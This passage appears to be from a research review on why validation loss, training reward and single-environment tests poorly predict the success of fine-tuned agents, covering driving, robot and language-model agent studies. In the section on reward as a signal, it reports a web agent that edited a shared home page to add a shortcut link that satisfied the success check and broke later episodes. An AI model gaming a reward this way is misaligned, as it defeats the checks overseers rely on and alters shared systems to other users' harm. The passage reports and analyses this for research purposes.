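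The researchers then took one checkpoint that walked well, changed its weights slightly in two directions, and ran 20 rollouts at each point. Validation loss changed almost linearly across these points, while the reward fluctuated sharply. A slight difference in one movement alters the walker's posture, which alters the next movement, and over hundreds of steps the walker may fall.

They traced the swings to the randomness of training on small batches of examples. The swings persisted with larger networks, with standard regularisation and with an unlimited supply of new expert episodes. Larger batches and a rapidly shrinking learning rate helped but slowed training considerably. The most effective remedy was a running average of the weights, updated after each training step by mixing a small fraction of the new weights into the old average. This reduced the swings in every set-up they tried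 and never lowered performance.

They also constructed a system in which a change of size δ in the policy raises the loss by at most a constant times Tδ², while the lost reward can grow exponentially with Tδ. This is much worse than Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound, which limits the lost reward by counting any disagreement with the expert as a full error. That count is of little use in continuous control, because the imitator's movements almost never match the expert's exactly.

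A text agent chooses among distinct commands, and a small change in its weights often changes none of its choices. But when one command does change, the rest of the episode can change too. In a preliminary experiment, Block and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter language model on simple stories and had it continue a story after every update. A single update changed the continuation from a quarrel over a ball to an agreement to share it. The researchers measured how much the texts diverged, not whether they got worse, so the experiment shows that long outputs are sensitive to small weight changes, but not whether this sensitivity makes an agent perform worse.

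### What driving and robot experiments found

Robotics researchers met this problem before language-model agents became common. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer a simulated car and tested them at several points in training, with 25 trips per evaluation. In a new town with new weather, they compared the models' success rates with their squared error in predicting an expert's steering, but only for the half of the models with the lowest error.

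The correlation had an absolute value of 0.39. It rose to 0.54 when the validation recordings included disturbances to the steering and the corrections that followed, and to 0.77 when views from two side cameras were added to the front view. The side cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so they recorded roughly what a car would see if it had turned off course. The researchers concluded that a good driver must also predict the right action away from the expert's path, so validation data should include recoveries.

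Changing the error measure also helped. Counting how often the steering was off by more than a set proportion raised the correlation on ordinary recordings to 0.64. In 12 comparisons that imitated a developer's choice between settings, choosing by this measure found the best driver ten times, while choosing by squared error found it six times. Weighting errors by the car's speed did not help.

Two of the models had similar average prediction errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The first made a large steering error in a turn, but this had little effect on its average error because the average also included a long stretch of accurate driving.

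Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared ways of choosing a checkpoint. They trained simulated robot arms on human demonstrations of tasks such as lifting a cube or fitting a nut onto a rod, and ran 50 rollouts at regular intervals during training. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss had a success rate 10% to 100% below that of the best checkpoint. The last checkpoint's shortfall was in the same range.

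Part of that shortfall is probably chance. The researchers evaluated up to 40 checkpoints per run and compared the selected one with the highest-scoring one. If all 40 had a true success rate of 50%, the luckiest would score about 65% in 50 rollouts, and any other checkpoint would score about 23% lower on average. Luck on that scale could explain a drop of 10%, but not a drop of 100%, where the selected checkpoint never succeeded and another did.

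More recent experiments include vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) trained four models on 12 to 200 recorded episodes and tested them on a real arm. More data lowered the held-out error and raised success for all four. One model, ACT, went from 1 success in 40 attempts with 12 episodes to 37 in 40 with 100. The vision-language-action model π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 attempts with only 12 episodes.

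In these results, held-out error was almost a stand-in for the amount of data, which makes it look like a good predictor of success. Its correlation with the logarithm of the episode count was between −0.95 and −0.99, and its link with success disappeared among checkpoints trained on the same episodes. *WorldToken* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated kitchen. Prediction error and success had a rank correlation of −0.98 across 50 policies, but the trend did not reliably order policies that were close together. A developer choosing among checkpoints from one training run has to make this kind of close comparison.

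*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared two versions of the model OpenVLA on an industrial arm. The newer version predicted individual movements more accurately, but both versions and a simpler imitation-learning baseline drifted off course or stalled when they acted on the results of their own movements.

These results come from systems with cameras, motors and continuous movements, and many of the prediction errors are distances instead of log-probabilities. They are good evidence that single-step error can miss what matters in a rollout, but weaker evidence about how often this happens with text agents, which may recover from a wrong command more easily than a car recovers from a wrong turn.

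### Teaching the agent from its own situations

If agents fail because they reach situations their recordings do not cover, recordings that start from those situations should help more than additional full demonstrations. Ross and colleagues built the DAgger (dataset aggregation) algorithm on this idea. It runs the current agent, collects the action the expert would have taken in each situation the agent reached, adds these actions to the training data and trains the agent again.

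*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* tested a version for language-model agents. The researchers first fine-tuned a small student model on full demonstrations by a stronger teacher model. They then let the student act, interrupted it at a random step and had the teacher continue from there. They retrained the original model on both the demonstrations and the continuations, computing the loss only on the teacher's actions. The student's earlier actions stayed in the context, so the model learned what to do after the student's mistakes without learning to make them.

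They compared the result with agents trained on larger numbers of full demonstrations. The three benchmarks were HotpotQA, where the agent searches Wikipedia to answer questions; OpenThoughts-TB-Dev, a set of command-line tasks; and ALFWorld.

| Benchmark | Step limit | Teacher steps per continuation | Gain over the best agent trained only on full demonstrations, in percentage points (95% interval) | Saving in teacher cost |
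|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA | 5 | up to 2 | 0.50 (0.14 to 0.86) | 20% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-Dev | 32 | up to 3 | 5.43 (0.43 to 10.41) | 83% |
| ALFWorld | 50 | until the episode ends | 1.12 (−1.49 to 3.82) | 5% |

The continuations did at least as well with less teacher effort, so the amount of teaching does not explain the gains. Their length also mattered on the command-line tasks, where three teacher steps gave a success rate 7.76 points higher than one step, with 11% more teacher effort. One step may correct a mistake without showing how to recover afterwards.

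In another variant, the teacher continued only the episodes the student had failed, and the researchers kept only the continuations that succeeded. On ALFWorld, this cut the teacher's output by 41.5% compared with continuing every episode to the end. The success rate was 1.40 points lower, well within the margin of error. Much of the useful teaching therefore seems to come from episodes where the student failed, as the theory of compounding errors predicts.

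The support for that theory is mixed. Compounding should matter least in short episodes, and the gain on HotpotQA, which has a limit of five steps, was small. But ALFWorld has the longest episodes of the three, and the interval for its gain over the best cloned agent includes zero. The three experiments also used different students and teachers, so they cannot isolate the effect of episode length. The researchers chose the continuation lengths in the table by their test results, which biases the reported scores upward, though they chose the strongest competing agent in the same way.

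The tests show that practice in its own situations may help the student with unseen instances of the six ALFWorld task types. The researchers trained it on all six, so they could not test it on unseen types. This experiment also did not compare validation loss with success, which the study did separately by testing a series of checkpoints.

### Why familiar tasks leave new ones open

A loss of zero would guarantee that the agent matches the expert on familiar tasks, but not on an unseen task type.

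Take the split that Ferraz and colleagues used, with training tasks that involve placing, examining and cleaning objects. Two agents could learn different rules for what to do after picking something up:

- The first agent goes to the sink if the task mentions cleaning. Otherwise it follows the routine for placing or examining.
- The second agent goes to whichever appliance the task calls for. If the task calls for none, it follows the same routine for placing or examining.

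The two agents can assign the same probability to every token in the training and validation trajectories, which makes their losses identical. Adding validation data from the three familiar task types would not distinguish them. But when asked to put a hot mug in a cabinet, the first agent delivers a cold mug and fails, while the second goes to the microwave to heat it.

Two-object tasks also require behavior that the validation set doesn't cover. A recording of an ordinary placing task ends as soon as the object is in the drawer, so no token in the validation set depends on what the agent would do next. After placing one candle, one agent might look for a second while another picks up the first one again.

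D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They showed that such models can behave very differently when deployed outside that domain. Developers cannot use the held-out data to choose between these models, and details they usually ignore, such as the random seed, may determine which one they get.

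In the driving experiments, Codevilla and colleagues trained one model without regularisation and another with strong regularisation and altered images. In the training town, their squared errors were nearly equal, at 0.0014 and 0.0013, and they completed 92% and 88% of trips. In the new town, the first completed 2 of 25 trips (8%) and the second 9 of 25 (36%). The second model also had the lower steering error on recordings from the new town, at 0.0051 against 0.0092, so recordings of a new task can be informative where they exist.

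Behaviour on familiar tasks is related in practice to behaviour on new ones, because the same weights produce both and pretraining text includes a great deal about things like microwaves. Fine-tuning on cleaning tasks might strengthen a general habit of preparing an object before putting it away, or it might replace what the model learned about heating in pretraining with a fixed routine. Either change could occur with the same loss on cleaning tasks.

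New tasks also make recovery more valuable, because agents make more mistakes on them. If an unfamiliar task raised Agent A's error rate from 1% to 10% and Agent B's from 5% to 20%, Agent A would complete 4% of 30-step episodes. Agent B would complete 74% if it still recovered from 95% of its errors. Its recovery rate could be much lower on new tasks, though, since an agent that has never used a microwave may not notice that it has gone wrong. Only rollouts on the new tasks can show how often it notices and recovers.

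## Training runs in which agents kept improving after validation loss rose

Two studies from 2026 measured validation loss and task success as language-model agents trained. In both, the loss reached its minimum early and then rose, while the agents kept completing more tasks. Ferraz and colleagues at NAVER LABS Europe tested their agents on new task types as well as new instances, but published the results only as plots. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* gives exact figures from much larger tests, but those tests covered only new instances.

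### Fifty epochs of household and science tasks

Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on only the easy task types. They trained for up to 50 epochs with a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and no penalty on large weights.

Every five epochs, the researchers tested the agent on two groups of tasks it had not trained on, one easy and one hard. In ALFWorld, these were 73 new instances of the easy task types and 61 tasks of the hard types (heating, cooling and placing two objects). ScienceWorld has 30 kinds of task, which the researchers split into 17 easy ones, such as boiling, melting, finding living things and comparing lifespans, and 13 hard ones, such as mixing paints, testing conductivity, growing plants and working out how plants inherit traits. To save time, they used at most five variations of each ScienceWorld task, for a total of 85 easy and 64 hard test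 tasks.

The labels "easy" and "hard" describe a task's role in the experiment better than its difficulty. In ALFWorld, the scripted expert completed 97.5% of the easy training tasks but only 62.2% of the hard ones, so the hard types would probably be harder even for an agent trained on them. In ScienceWorld, the expert did slightly better on the hard group (99.0%) than on the easy group (93.7%).

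On ALFWorld, validation loss typically reached its lowest point within the first few epochs and then rose steadily. Success on both groups of tasks could keep improving long after that minimum, so a developer who stopped there would have missed the later gains. The pattern was the same on ScienceWorld, where success on the hard task types often kept rising well beyond epoch 10 and in several settings was highest near the end of the 50 epochs.

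The improvement was uneven, and some late checkpoints performed far worse than those around them. Block and colleagues saw similar swings in simulated walkers and reduced them by lowering the learning rate during training. Ferraz and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, so late updates could still be large enough to make a good agent worse. Small dips may be due to chance because the test sets are small. Sharp drops are less likely to be, and they make the last checkpoint of a long run a risky choice.

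The loss and the success rate also diverged on unseen instances of the easy types. The validation trajectories and these test tasks involved the same kinds of task, so a change of task type cannot be the only cause.

The agents used greedy decoding, so growing confidence alone cannot explain the rise in success. Because ALFWorld's commands have fixed wording, differences in phrasing can explain little of the rise in loss there.

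Ferraz and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and all the long runs used one model. They give no table of values, so a reader cannot calculate how much success would have been lost by stopping at the loss minimum. The validation trajectories covered only the easy task types, so the curves don't show whether loss on recordings of heating and cooling would have been a better guide to success on those tasks.

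### Agents that look up past episodes

Half of the curves come from a second kind of agent, which retrieves records of past episodes before it acts. Ferraz and colleagues call the method ExpRAG-LoRA. In their standard fine-tuning set-up, it works as follows:

1. A separate model converts the description of the new task into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
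2. The system compares this vector with those of stored episodes and picks the two closest matches.
3. It adds the records of both episodes to the agent's opening message, marked as successes or failures.
4. The agent then acts as usual, with the two records in its context.

The training conversations contain retrieved episodes too, so the model learns to make use of them.

When the researchers test this agent on hard ALFWorld tasks, its store holds 1,805 expert episodes of the hard types. For a task such as putting a hot mug in a cabinet, the agent's context may therefore include a record of the expert heating a mug, even though its weights have never been trained on heating. If its success on hard tasks rises over 50 epochs, it may be getting better at following examples rather than at working out unfamiliar tasks.

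The retrieval-trained Llama agent relied heavily on the examples in its store. It completed 80.3% of the hard ALFWorld tasks with the full store, 34.4% with only easy-type episodes, and 14.8% with an empty store. A Llama agent fine-tuned without retrieval completed 21.3% when it had no examples, so the retrieval-trained agent was, if anything, worse without them.

A few relevant examples produced most of the gain from retrieval. Ministral 3-8B, another openly available model, averaged 91.8% over three random seeds with the full store of hard-type episodes, and 83.6% with only 15 of them, five for each hard type. With an empty store it averaged 30.6%, almost the same as the 31.1% of the version fine-tuned without retrieval.

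If an agent must handle new task types without demonstrations, the relevant curves are therefore those for the plain LoRA agent. The retrieval curves apply when the developer can collect a few expert episodes of each new type before deployment.

### Low success on new task types

Rising success on the hard types does not mean that the agents mastered them. For their main comparison of four models, Ferraz and colleagues trained for a fixed 10 epochs on ALFWorld and 30 on ScienceWorld, a compromise between performance, cost and robustness. The ALFWorld success rates were:

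| Model | Hard tasks before fine-tuning | Easy tasks after LoRA | Hard tasks after LoRA | Hard tasks after LoRA with retrieval in training and testing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ministral 3-8B | 0.0% | 98.6% | 34.4% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.0% | 61.6% | 1.6% | 73.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 23.0% | 86.3% | 21.3% | 90.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 3.3% | 98.6% | 23.0% | 91.8% |

After fine-tuning without retrieval, Ministral completed 72 of the 73 easy tasks and 21 of the 61 hard ones. It had completed none of the hard tasks before fine-tuning, so training on placing, examining and cleaning helped it with heating, cooling and handling two objects.

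Fine-tuning on the easy task types did not always help with the hard ones. Qwen 2.5-7B's success rate on the easy tasks rose from 35.6% to 86.3%, but the number of hard tasks it completed fell from 14 to 13. The researchers suspect that its original training included ALFWorld tasks or close variants, which would explain why it performed unusually well before fine-tuning. Gemma completed one hard task after fine-tuning.

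ScienceWorld was harder still. Without retrieval, the four fine-tuned models completed 6.3% to 15.6% of its hard tasks and 8.2% to 43.5% of its easy ones.

Longer training might have raised some of these figures, since the Llama runs often improved after epoch 10. But a success rate can climb for 40 epochs and still be low at the end. An agent that improves from completing 13 of the 61 hard tasks to 25 has nearly doubled its success rate but still fails most of them.

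### Search agents that improved after their first epoch

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* has the more precise measurements. Its HotpotQA agents answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They write out their reasoning before each query, and each search returns three excerpts. The researchers fine-tuned all three billion weights of Qwen2.5-3B on demonstrations by a model with 235 billion weights.

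The training data covered 1,000 questions, with one, two, three or four demonstrations of each. The researchers trained on each amount of data for three, five and seven epochs, making 12 runs. They measured validation loss on the teacher's demonstrations for 818 other tasks, and success on a development set of 3,000 further questions. Neither set overlapped with the training questions or the final test.

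The seven-epoch runs had these success rates on the development set:

| Demonstrations per question | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 6 | Epoch 7 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 45.4% | 49.3% | 51.7% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 52.1% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 48.0% | 50.3% | 51.0% | 51.8% | 51.7% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| 3 | 48.6% | 50.5% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 52.3% | 52.6% |
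| 4 | 50.0% | 50.7% | 52.1% | 53.2% | 53.2% | 52.7% | 53.9% |

In the run with one demonstration per question, validation loss is lowest after the first epoch, when the agent answers 45.4% of the questions correctly. Loss then rises with every epoch, but success also rises, by 3.9 points in the second epoch and 2.4 in the third, before levelling off. The best checkpoint, after epoch 6, answers 52.1% correctly. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have lowered success by 6.7 points, or about 200 of the 3,000 questions.

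After the third epoch, the choice of checkpoint hardly mattered in this run. The last five success rates lie within one point of each other, and each has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Epoch 6 may therefore not have been better than epoch 3, but both were almost certainly better than epoch 1.

The other runs were similar. The researchers logged validation loss in 11 of the 12, and in ten of those the checkpoint after epoch 1 had the lowest loss. The checkpoint with the highest task success came from epoch 3 or later in all 11. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have reduced success by 2.1 to 6.7 points, with a median of 3.9. The twelfth run, apparently the one without a loss curve, did best after epoch 2, but only by 0.1 points over epoch 3.

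Picking the highest of several noisy scores slightly exaggerates these losses. But the last checkpoint, which was not chosen by its score, also beat the first in all 12 runs, by 1.6 to 6.6 points.

The researchers ran the same sweep for 36 agents trained partly on data in which a teacher continued the student's own attempts. They do not report validation loss for these runs, but in every run the checkpoint after epoch 1 had the lowest success rate.

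### Why the first epoch was too early

Validation loss rose in steps, each at the boundary between two epochs, when the model began to see the same demonstrations again. This suggests that repetition drove the loss up, rather than the growing number of updates.

Repetition did not make the agent worse, however. One pass over four demonstrations per question and four passes over one demonstration per question involve the same number of training examples. The first gave success rates of 49.6% to 50.7%, depending on the planned length of the run, and the second gave 51.1% and 51.5%. These differences could be noise, but fresh demonstrations of the same questions had no visible advantage over repeated ones. The agent apparently needed more training after a single pass over 1,000 demonstrations, although its validation loss was already at its minimum.

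This also explains why choosing a checkpoint by validation loss did less harm when there was more data, since the first epoch then contains more training. Keeping the first checkpoint lowered the score by 5.2 to 6.7 points with one demonstration per question, and by 1.7 to 3.9 points with four.

The falling learning rate may explain part of the improvement, but not all of it. In these runs, the learning rate rose briefly and then fell along a curve almost to zero, so later checkpoints benefited from smaller, steadier updates. But with one demonstration per question, the epoch-3 checkpoint scored 49.7% in the three-epoch run, where the learning rate had almost reached zero, and 51.7% in the seven-epoch run, where it was still high. Ferraz and colleagues' agents also improved late in training, with a constant learning rate.

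Sampling may account for part of the 6.7-point gain. The search agents sampled their tokens, and greater confidence alone can make a sampling agent more accurate. The epoch 1 checkpoint might therefore have achieved some of the gain with greedy decoding, which the checkpoint sweep did not test. Sampling cannot explain Ferraz and colleagues' results, though, because their agents used greedy decoding.

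Differences in wording probably matter more here than in Ferraz and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, because the loss covers the teacher's written reasoning as well as its search queries and answers.

### Late peaks in ALFWorld

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* also tracked ALFWorld agents through training. The student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was a much smaller model and learned from a few dozen demonstrations of each of 32 tasks, spread evenly over all six task types. The researchers trained it on 15 mixtures of demonstrations and teacher continuations, for eight epochs each, and saved a checkpoint every half epoch.

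The 15 runs produced 240 checkpoints to test. Each checkpoint attempted 96 development tasks eight times, or 768 episodes per checkpoint. In every run, the checkpoint with the highest success rate came between epochs 5 and 8.

This sweep shows that the agents needed at least five epochs to reach their best results, but the researchers do not report validation loss, so we cannot tell whether it had started to rise by then. The learning rate again fell during training, which favours late checkpoints.

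For a separate ALFWorld experiment, the study gives success rates after every epoch. The student there was Qwen3-0.6B, trained on 128 full demonstrations and 384 short teacher continuations:

| Official test set | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 6 | Epoch 7 | Epoch 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Seen" rooms | 53.6% | 52.3% | 60.7% | 72.9% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 76.3% | 82.7% |
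| "Unseen" rooms | 58.4% | 56.9% | 57.7% | 71.6% | 75.6% | 76.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% |

Success on the unseen rooms barely changed for three epochs, then rose by 14 points in a single epoch. A developer who had watched only the first three epochs would have had little reason to continue. Both success rates dipped at epoch 7 and recovered at epoch 8, so a single poor checkpoint did not mean that the agent had stopped improving.

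Like the HotpotQA questions, these tasks are all new instances of familiar types, so none of these sweeps tests whether longer training helps with a new type of task.

The ALFWorld success rates in this study are not directly comparable with those of Ferraz and colleagues, because this study gives the agent a list of the commands that are possible at each moment. Ferraz and colleagues withhold that list because it gives away information about what to do next. In their early tests, withholding it reduced the performance of untrained models by about 15%.

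*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such lists, and object placement that follows learnable patterns, affect what one can conclude from a success rate. It recommends also reporting the score of a fixed script that ignores its observations and the agent's own score after a change to the interface. These scores would help to interpret the late gains, because an agent trained for more epochs on ALFWorld may partly be learning where the simulator tends to put candles and mugs. That knowledge would help with easy and hard task types alike but would be of little use in a real house.

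### A partial replication

*Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same divergence in some runs but not others. The researchers prepared several versions of a set of agent trajectories, fine-tuned on each for four epochs (1,396 steps), and measured average accuracy on four benchmarks. They measured validation loss on a held-out 10% of the training data.

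Loss followed similar curves for three versions of the data, reaching a minimum near step 600 and then rising. Accuracy was highest at step 600 for one version. For the other two, it was highest at step 1,396 and was still climbing when training ended. Ordinary fine-tuning and one other variant also did best at step 600.

Early stopping would therefore have worked well for some of these agents and badly for others, and the loss curves did not show which. The comparison is coarse. Running the agents on all four benchmarks was expensive, so the researchers tested only four checkpoints, and an agent that did best at step 600 might have done better at a step they did not test. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat late improvement as a general rule.

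### The missing experiment

Together, the two main studies make it unlikely that the divergence comes from one particular way of training or testing an agent. It appeared with LoRA and full fine-tuning, constant and falling learning rates, greedy decoding and sampling, and short fixed commands and free text. For new instances of familiar tasks, the HotpotQA sweep is strong evidence that the loss minimum can come too early, and it measures how much task success is lost by stopping there.

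There is much less evidence about new task types. It consists of Ferraz and colleagues' plots for one model, on 61 ALFWorld tasks and 64 ScienceWorld tasks, and half of those curves come from agents that could consult expert episodes of the new types. Neither study fine-tuned an agent in one environment and tracked its success in another, so neither provides evidence about unseen environments.

A more decisive experiment would fine-tune several models on the easy types without retrieval, repeat each run with different random seeds, and report the loss and success rate on both the easy and hard types at every checkpoint. The loss on the hard types would be the most informative addition. If it tracked success on those types, the problem would be validating on the wrong recordings, and a developer could fix it by recording a few expert episodes of each new type. If it rose while success improved,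 better recordings would not be enough, and the developer would have to run the agent on the tasks. Ferraz and colleagues already had the data to measure this loss, since their store of past episodes contained 1,123 successful expert trajectories of the hard ALFWorld types.

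## Training runs in which agents got worse while the training signal improved

In other experiments, agents lost abilities as training went on, and the measure their developers were watching showed little sign of the loss. The late gains described above therefore do not mean that developers should always train for longer.

### Web agents that imitated well and failed

*Fine-Tuning Web Agents* (Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper from the software company ServiceNow, trained Llama-3.1-8B to operate websites. It tested the model on WorkArena, a set of office tasks on ServiceNow's platform, such as ordering a laptop or filling in a form, and on MiniWoB, a set of much simpler toy web pages. At each step the agent reads its goal, a text outline of the page, its earlier thoughts and actions, and any error message. It then writes its reasoning and an action, such as clicking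 a particular element.

The experts were two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral Large 2. The researchers kept only successful episodes, leaving 32,000 on WorkArena with 140 million tokens in total. They fine-tuned at several learning rates, ran each experiment twice, and tracked task success and a modified version of the likelihood the model assigned to expert trajectories.

On new configurations of tasks from the training data (unseen instances), the learning rate that produced the worst predictor of the expert also produced the best WorkArena agent. This comparison is between separate runs, so it shows that how well a model imitated the expert was a poor guide to how well it performed as an agent, but it doesn't show that any model got worse during training.

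One agent got worse on wholly new tasks. The models trained at different learning rates all ended with similar likelihoods, but one of them, whose predictions were neither the best nor the worst, lost the ability to do tasks on both benchmarks. Training for longer or at a lower learning rate did not raise success on the new WorkArena tasks. The published results are curves with few numbers, so the size of the collapse is hard to state exactly.

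### What the failing agent did

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read the episodes from the first three checkpoints of an agent trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The agent did best on new tasks at the first checkpoint, after 5,120 training samples.

By 10,240 samples, the agent had almost stopped writing out its reasoning before acting. It completed only one task, reading a value from a dashboard, which needed hardly any navigation. Caccia and colleagues attributed this success to chance. At 15,360 samples, the reasoning was still missing.

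The agent had also begun to copy from the sample reply that every prompt included to show the correct format. In that reply, an agent has failed to set a year in a form and decides to click the element labelled "a324" instead. When the task was to switch to another user's account, the agent at both later checkpoints began every episode by clicking a324, whatever was on the page. The paper also describes a324 as a label from the training set, so the agent may have been recalling training episodes as well as copying the prompt.

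Fine-tuning made the agent good at unfamiliar form-filling tasks, which resembled forms in its training data, but the agent struggled with tasks that required navigation. It often made no progress on the kinds of task that the original model could not do at all.

Caccia and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. One is off-policy bias, the mismatch between the situations in the expert's recordings and those the agent's own actions lead to. The other is catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning damages abilities the model already had, in this case reasoning.

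The copied clicks fit the second explanation better. Episodes began with a useless click, before the agent had made any mistakes, so the mismatch does not explain that click, though it may have made later steps worse.

The researchers had collected expert episodes both with and without written reasoning. If the failing run trained on both kinds, the agent may have learned to skip the reasoning rather than forgotten how to do it. In a separate comparison of datasets of equal size, training only on episodes with reasoning raised WorkArena success by nearly 15 points over the original model and beat the next-best dataset by almost five points.

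A likelihood score could easily miss such a change. The first token or two of a reply can determine whether the agent reasons or goes straight to an action, but they have little weight in an average over a long reply. The later tokens are also scored given the expert's earlier tokens, so the reasoning has already begun.

The researchers proposed two remedies that could help distinguish between their two explanations. Adding the agent's own episodes to the training data would reduce the mismatch, and averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones would counteract forgetting. They left both for future work.

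### Stopping imitation early to start reinforcement learning

In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) studied how much imitation a web agent should do before it starts learning from its own attempts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on successful episodes by Llama-3.3-70B, all of which included written reasoning. They then started reinforcement learning from checkpoints taken at regular intervals during fine-tuning.

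Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times. In its standard form, attempt i, with reward r_i, gets the score

$$
A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}
$$

and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to learn from the comparison.

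The researchers sampled 1,370 training configurations to find good settings. The success rates for the Llama agents were:

| Agent | MiniWoB++, new goals | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new goals | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| SFT only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
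| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Teacher (Llama-3.3-70B) | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

New goals are unseen instances of the training tasks. The combination outperformed the other three student agents in every column, although its lead over SFT on new WorkArena tasks is within the margin of error. The teacher scored much higher than all four on those tasks.

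The best time to switch was early in SFT, but not at the very start. On new MiniWoB++ tasks, an agent that switched early matched the best result of SFT alone using about 6 exaFLOPs instead of 11 (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). An untrained agent rarely succeeds on WorkArena, so it has few successes to learn from.

Too much SFT may cause the opposite problem. The variety in the model's outputs dropped sharply at the start of SFT and then declined slowly. An agent that behaves almost identically on every attempt gives GRPO little to compare. Vattikonda and colleagues suggest that this loss of variety explains why the best reinforcement learning settings changed with the amount of SFT, but they did not test whether it also explains the advantage of switching early to reinforcement learning.

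SFT alone raised these agents' success on the new WorkArena tasks from 4.2% to 26.4%. But the researchers picked each checkpoint by its success on new goals, averaged over three neighbouring checkpoints, so the table would not show a later decline. WorkArena success levelled off at around 40% after nine or ten epochs, and 14 of the 33 tasks remained unsolved.

### When reward is the signal

Reward can be a poor guide even though it comes from the agent's own attempts and so avoids the mismatch with the expert. Vattikonda and colleagues gave their agents administrator rights on WorkArena, and during long training runs some of them found shortcuts. One agent was supposed to find a device in the hardware catalogue, but it edited its home page to add a direct link to the order form, which met the condition for success. The change remained after the episode ended and caused other agents that later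 encountered the page to fail.

Reinforcement learning can go on for too long even without a shortcut of this kind. Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B to adjust industrial PID controllers. These keep a quantity such as temperature at a target by reacting to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Three numbers, called gains, set how strongly the controller reacts to each. The model reads a description of how a process is behaving and recommends new gains, which a simulator tests.

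During SFT on 40,000 examples, validation loss fell from 0.767 at step 50 to 0.639 after the first epoch, then levelled off at about 0.623 without a sustained rise. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss. On 200 test cases, the first recommendation worked 86.5% of the time, up from 15.5% before training. They do not report success rates for the other SFT checkpoints, so the run shows that early stopping can produce a good model, but not that it picked the best one.

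The model then trained for 800 steps with GRPO, generating four recommendations for each simulated process. The reward was −1 for an invalid or unsafe recommendation, between −0.5 and 0 for a safe one that missed the performance targets, and between 0.5 and 1 for one that met them. Every 50 steps, the researchers tested the model on a fixed validation set of 200 processes.

| | Step 100 | Step 800 |
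|---|---:|---:|
| Validation cases solved by the first recommendation | 109 of 200 | 38 of 200 |
| Average score for reducing control error | 0.330 | 0.057 |

A fall from 54.5% to 19.0% is far too large to be chance. Each case allowed only one recommendation, so compounding errors cannot explain it either. Shou and colleagues attribute it to over-optimisation towards the training distribution. They kept the checkpoint from step 100, which solved 94.0% of the separate test cases on its first recommendation. (The validation scores come from a compressed version of the model, so they are useful for comparing checkpoints but do not indicate how well the final model works.)

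The researchers conclude that training reward alone is not a reliable way to choose a checkpoint. Their run is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because the reward's 25-step moving average also peaked near step 100, and a developer who stopped there would have done well. Individual reward readings varied a great deal, though, because each step used new processes and randomly sampled recommendations, whereas validation used greedy decoding on the same 200 cases. The run shows more clearly that keeping the final checkpoint would have been a serious mistake.

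### Success in one environment, failure in the next

Running the agent on tasks is a more direct test than loss or training reward, but the result may apply only to the environment in which it was measured. Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, retrained two existing kinds of agent, Agent-FLAN and AgentGym, on the Llama 3 and Mistral models. They compared them with their own method, which trains on invented environments. Success rates for the eight-billion-weight Llama agents, with an asterisk where the training data included the environment, were:

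| Agent | ALFWorld | BabyAI | ScienceWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2%* | 25.0% | 1.1% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentGym | 61.9%* | 47.3%* | 18.9%* | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| AgentRefine | 44.8% | 37.5% | 14.4% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, without agent training | 22.4% | 45.5% | 7.8% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent follows instructions, PDDL is a set of planning puzzles, and Jericho is a collection of text adventure games. A developer who tested only in ALFWorld would choose Agent-FLAN, which does worse than AgentRefine in all four other environments. The last row is a reference point, not a measurement from before fine-tuning, because the researchers mostly fine-tuned Llama's base version, which lacks the Instruct model's general instruction training.

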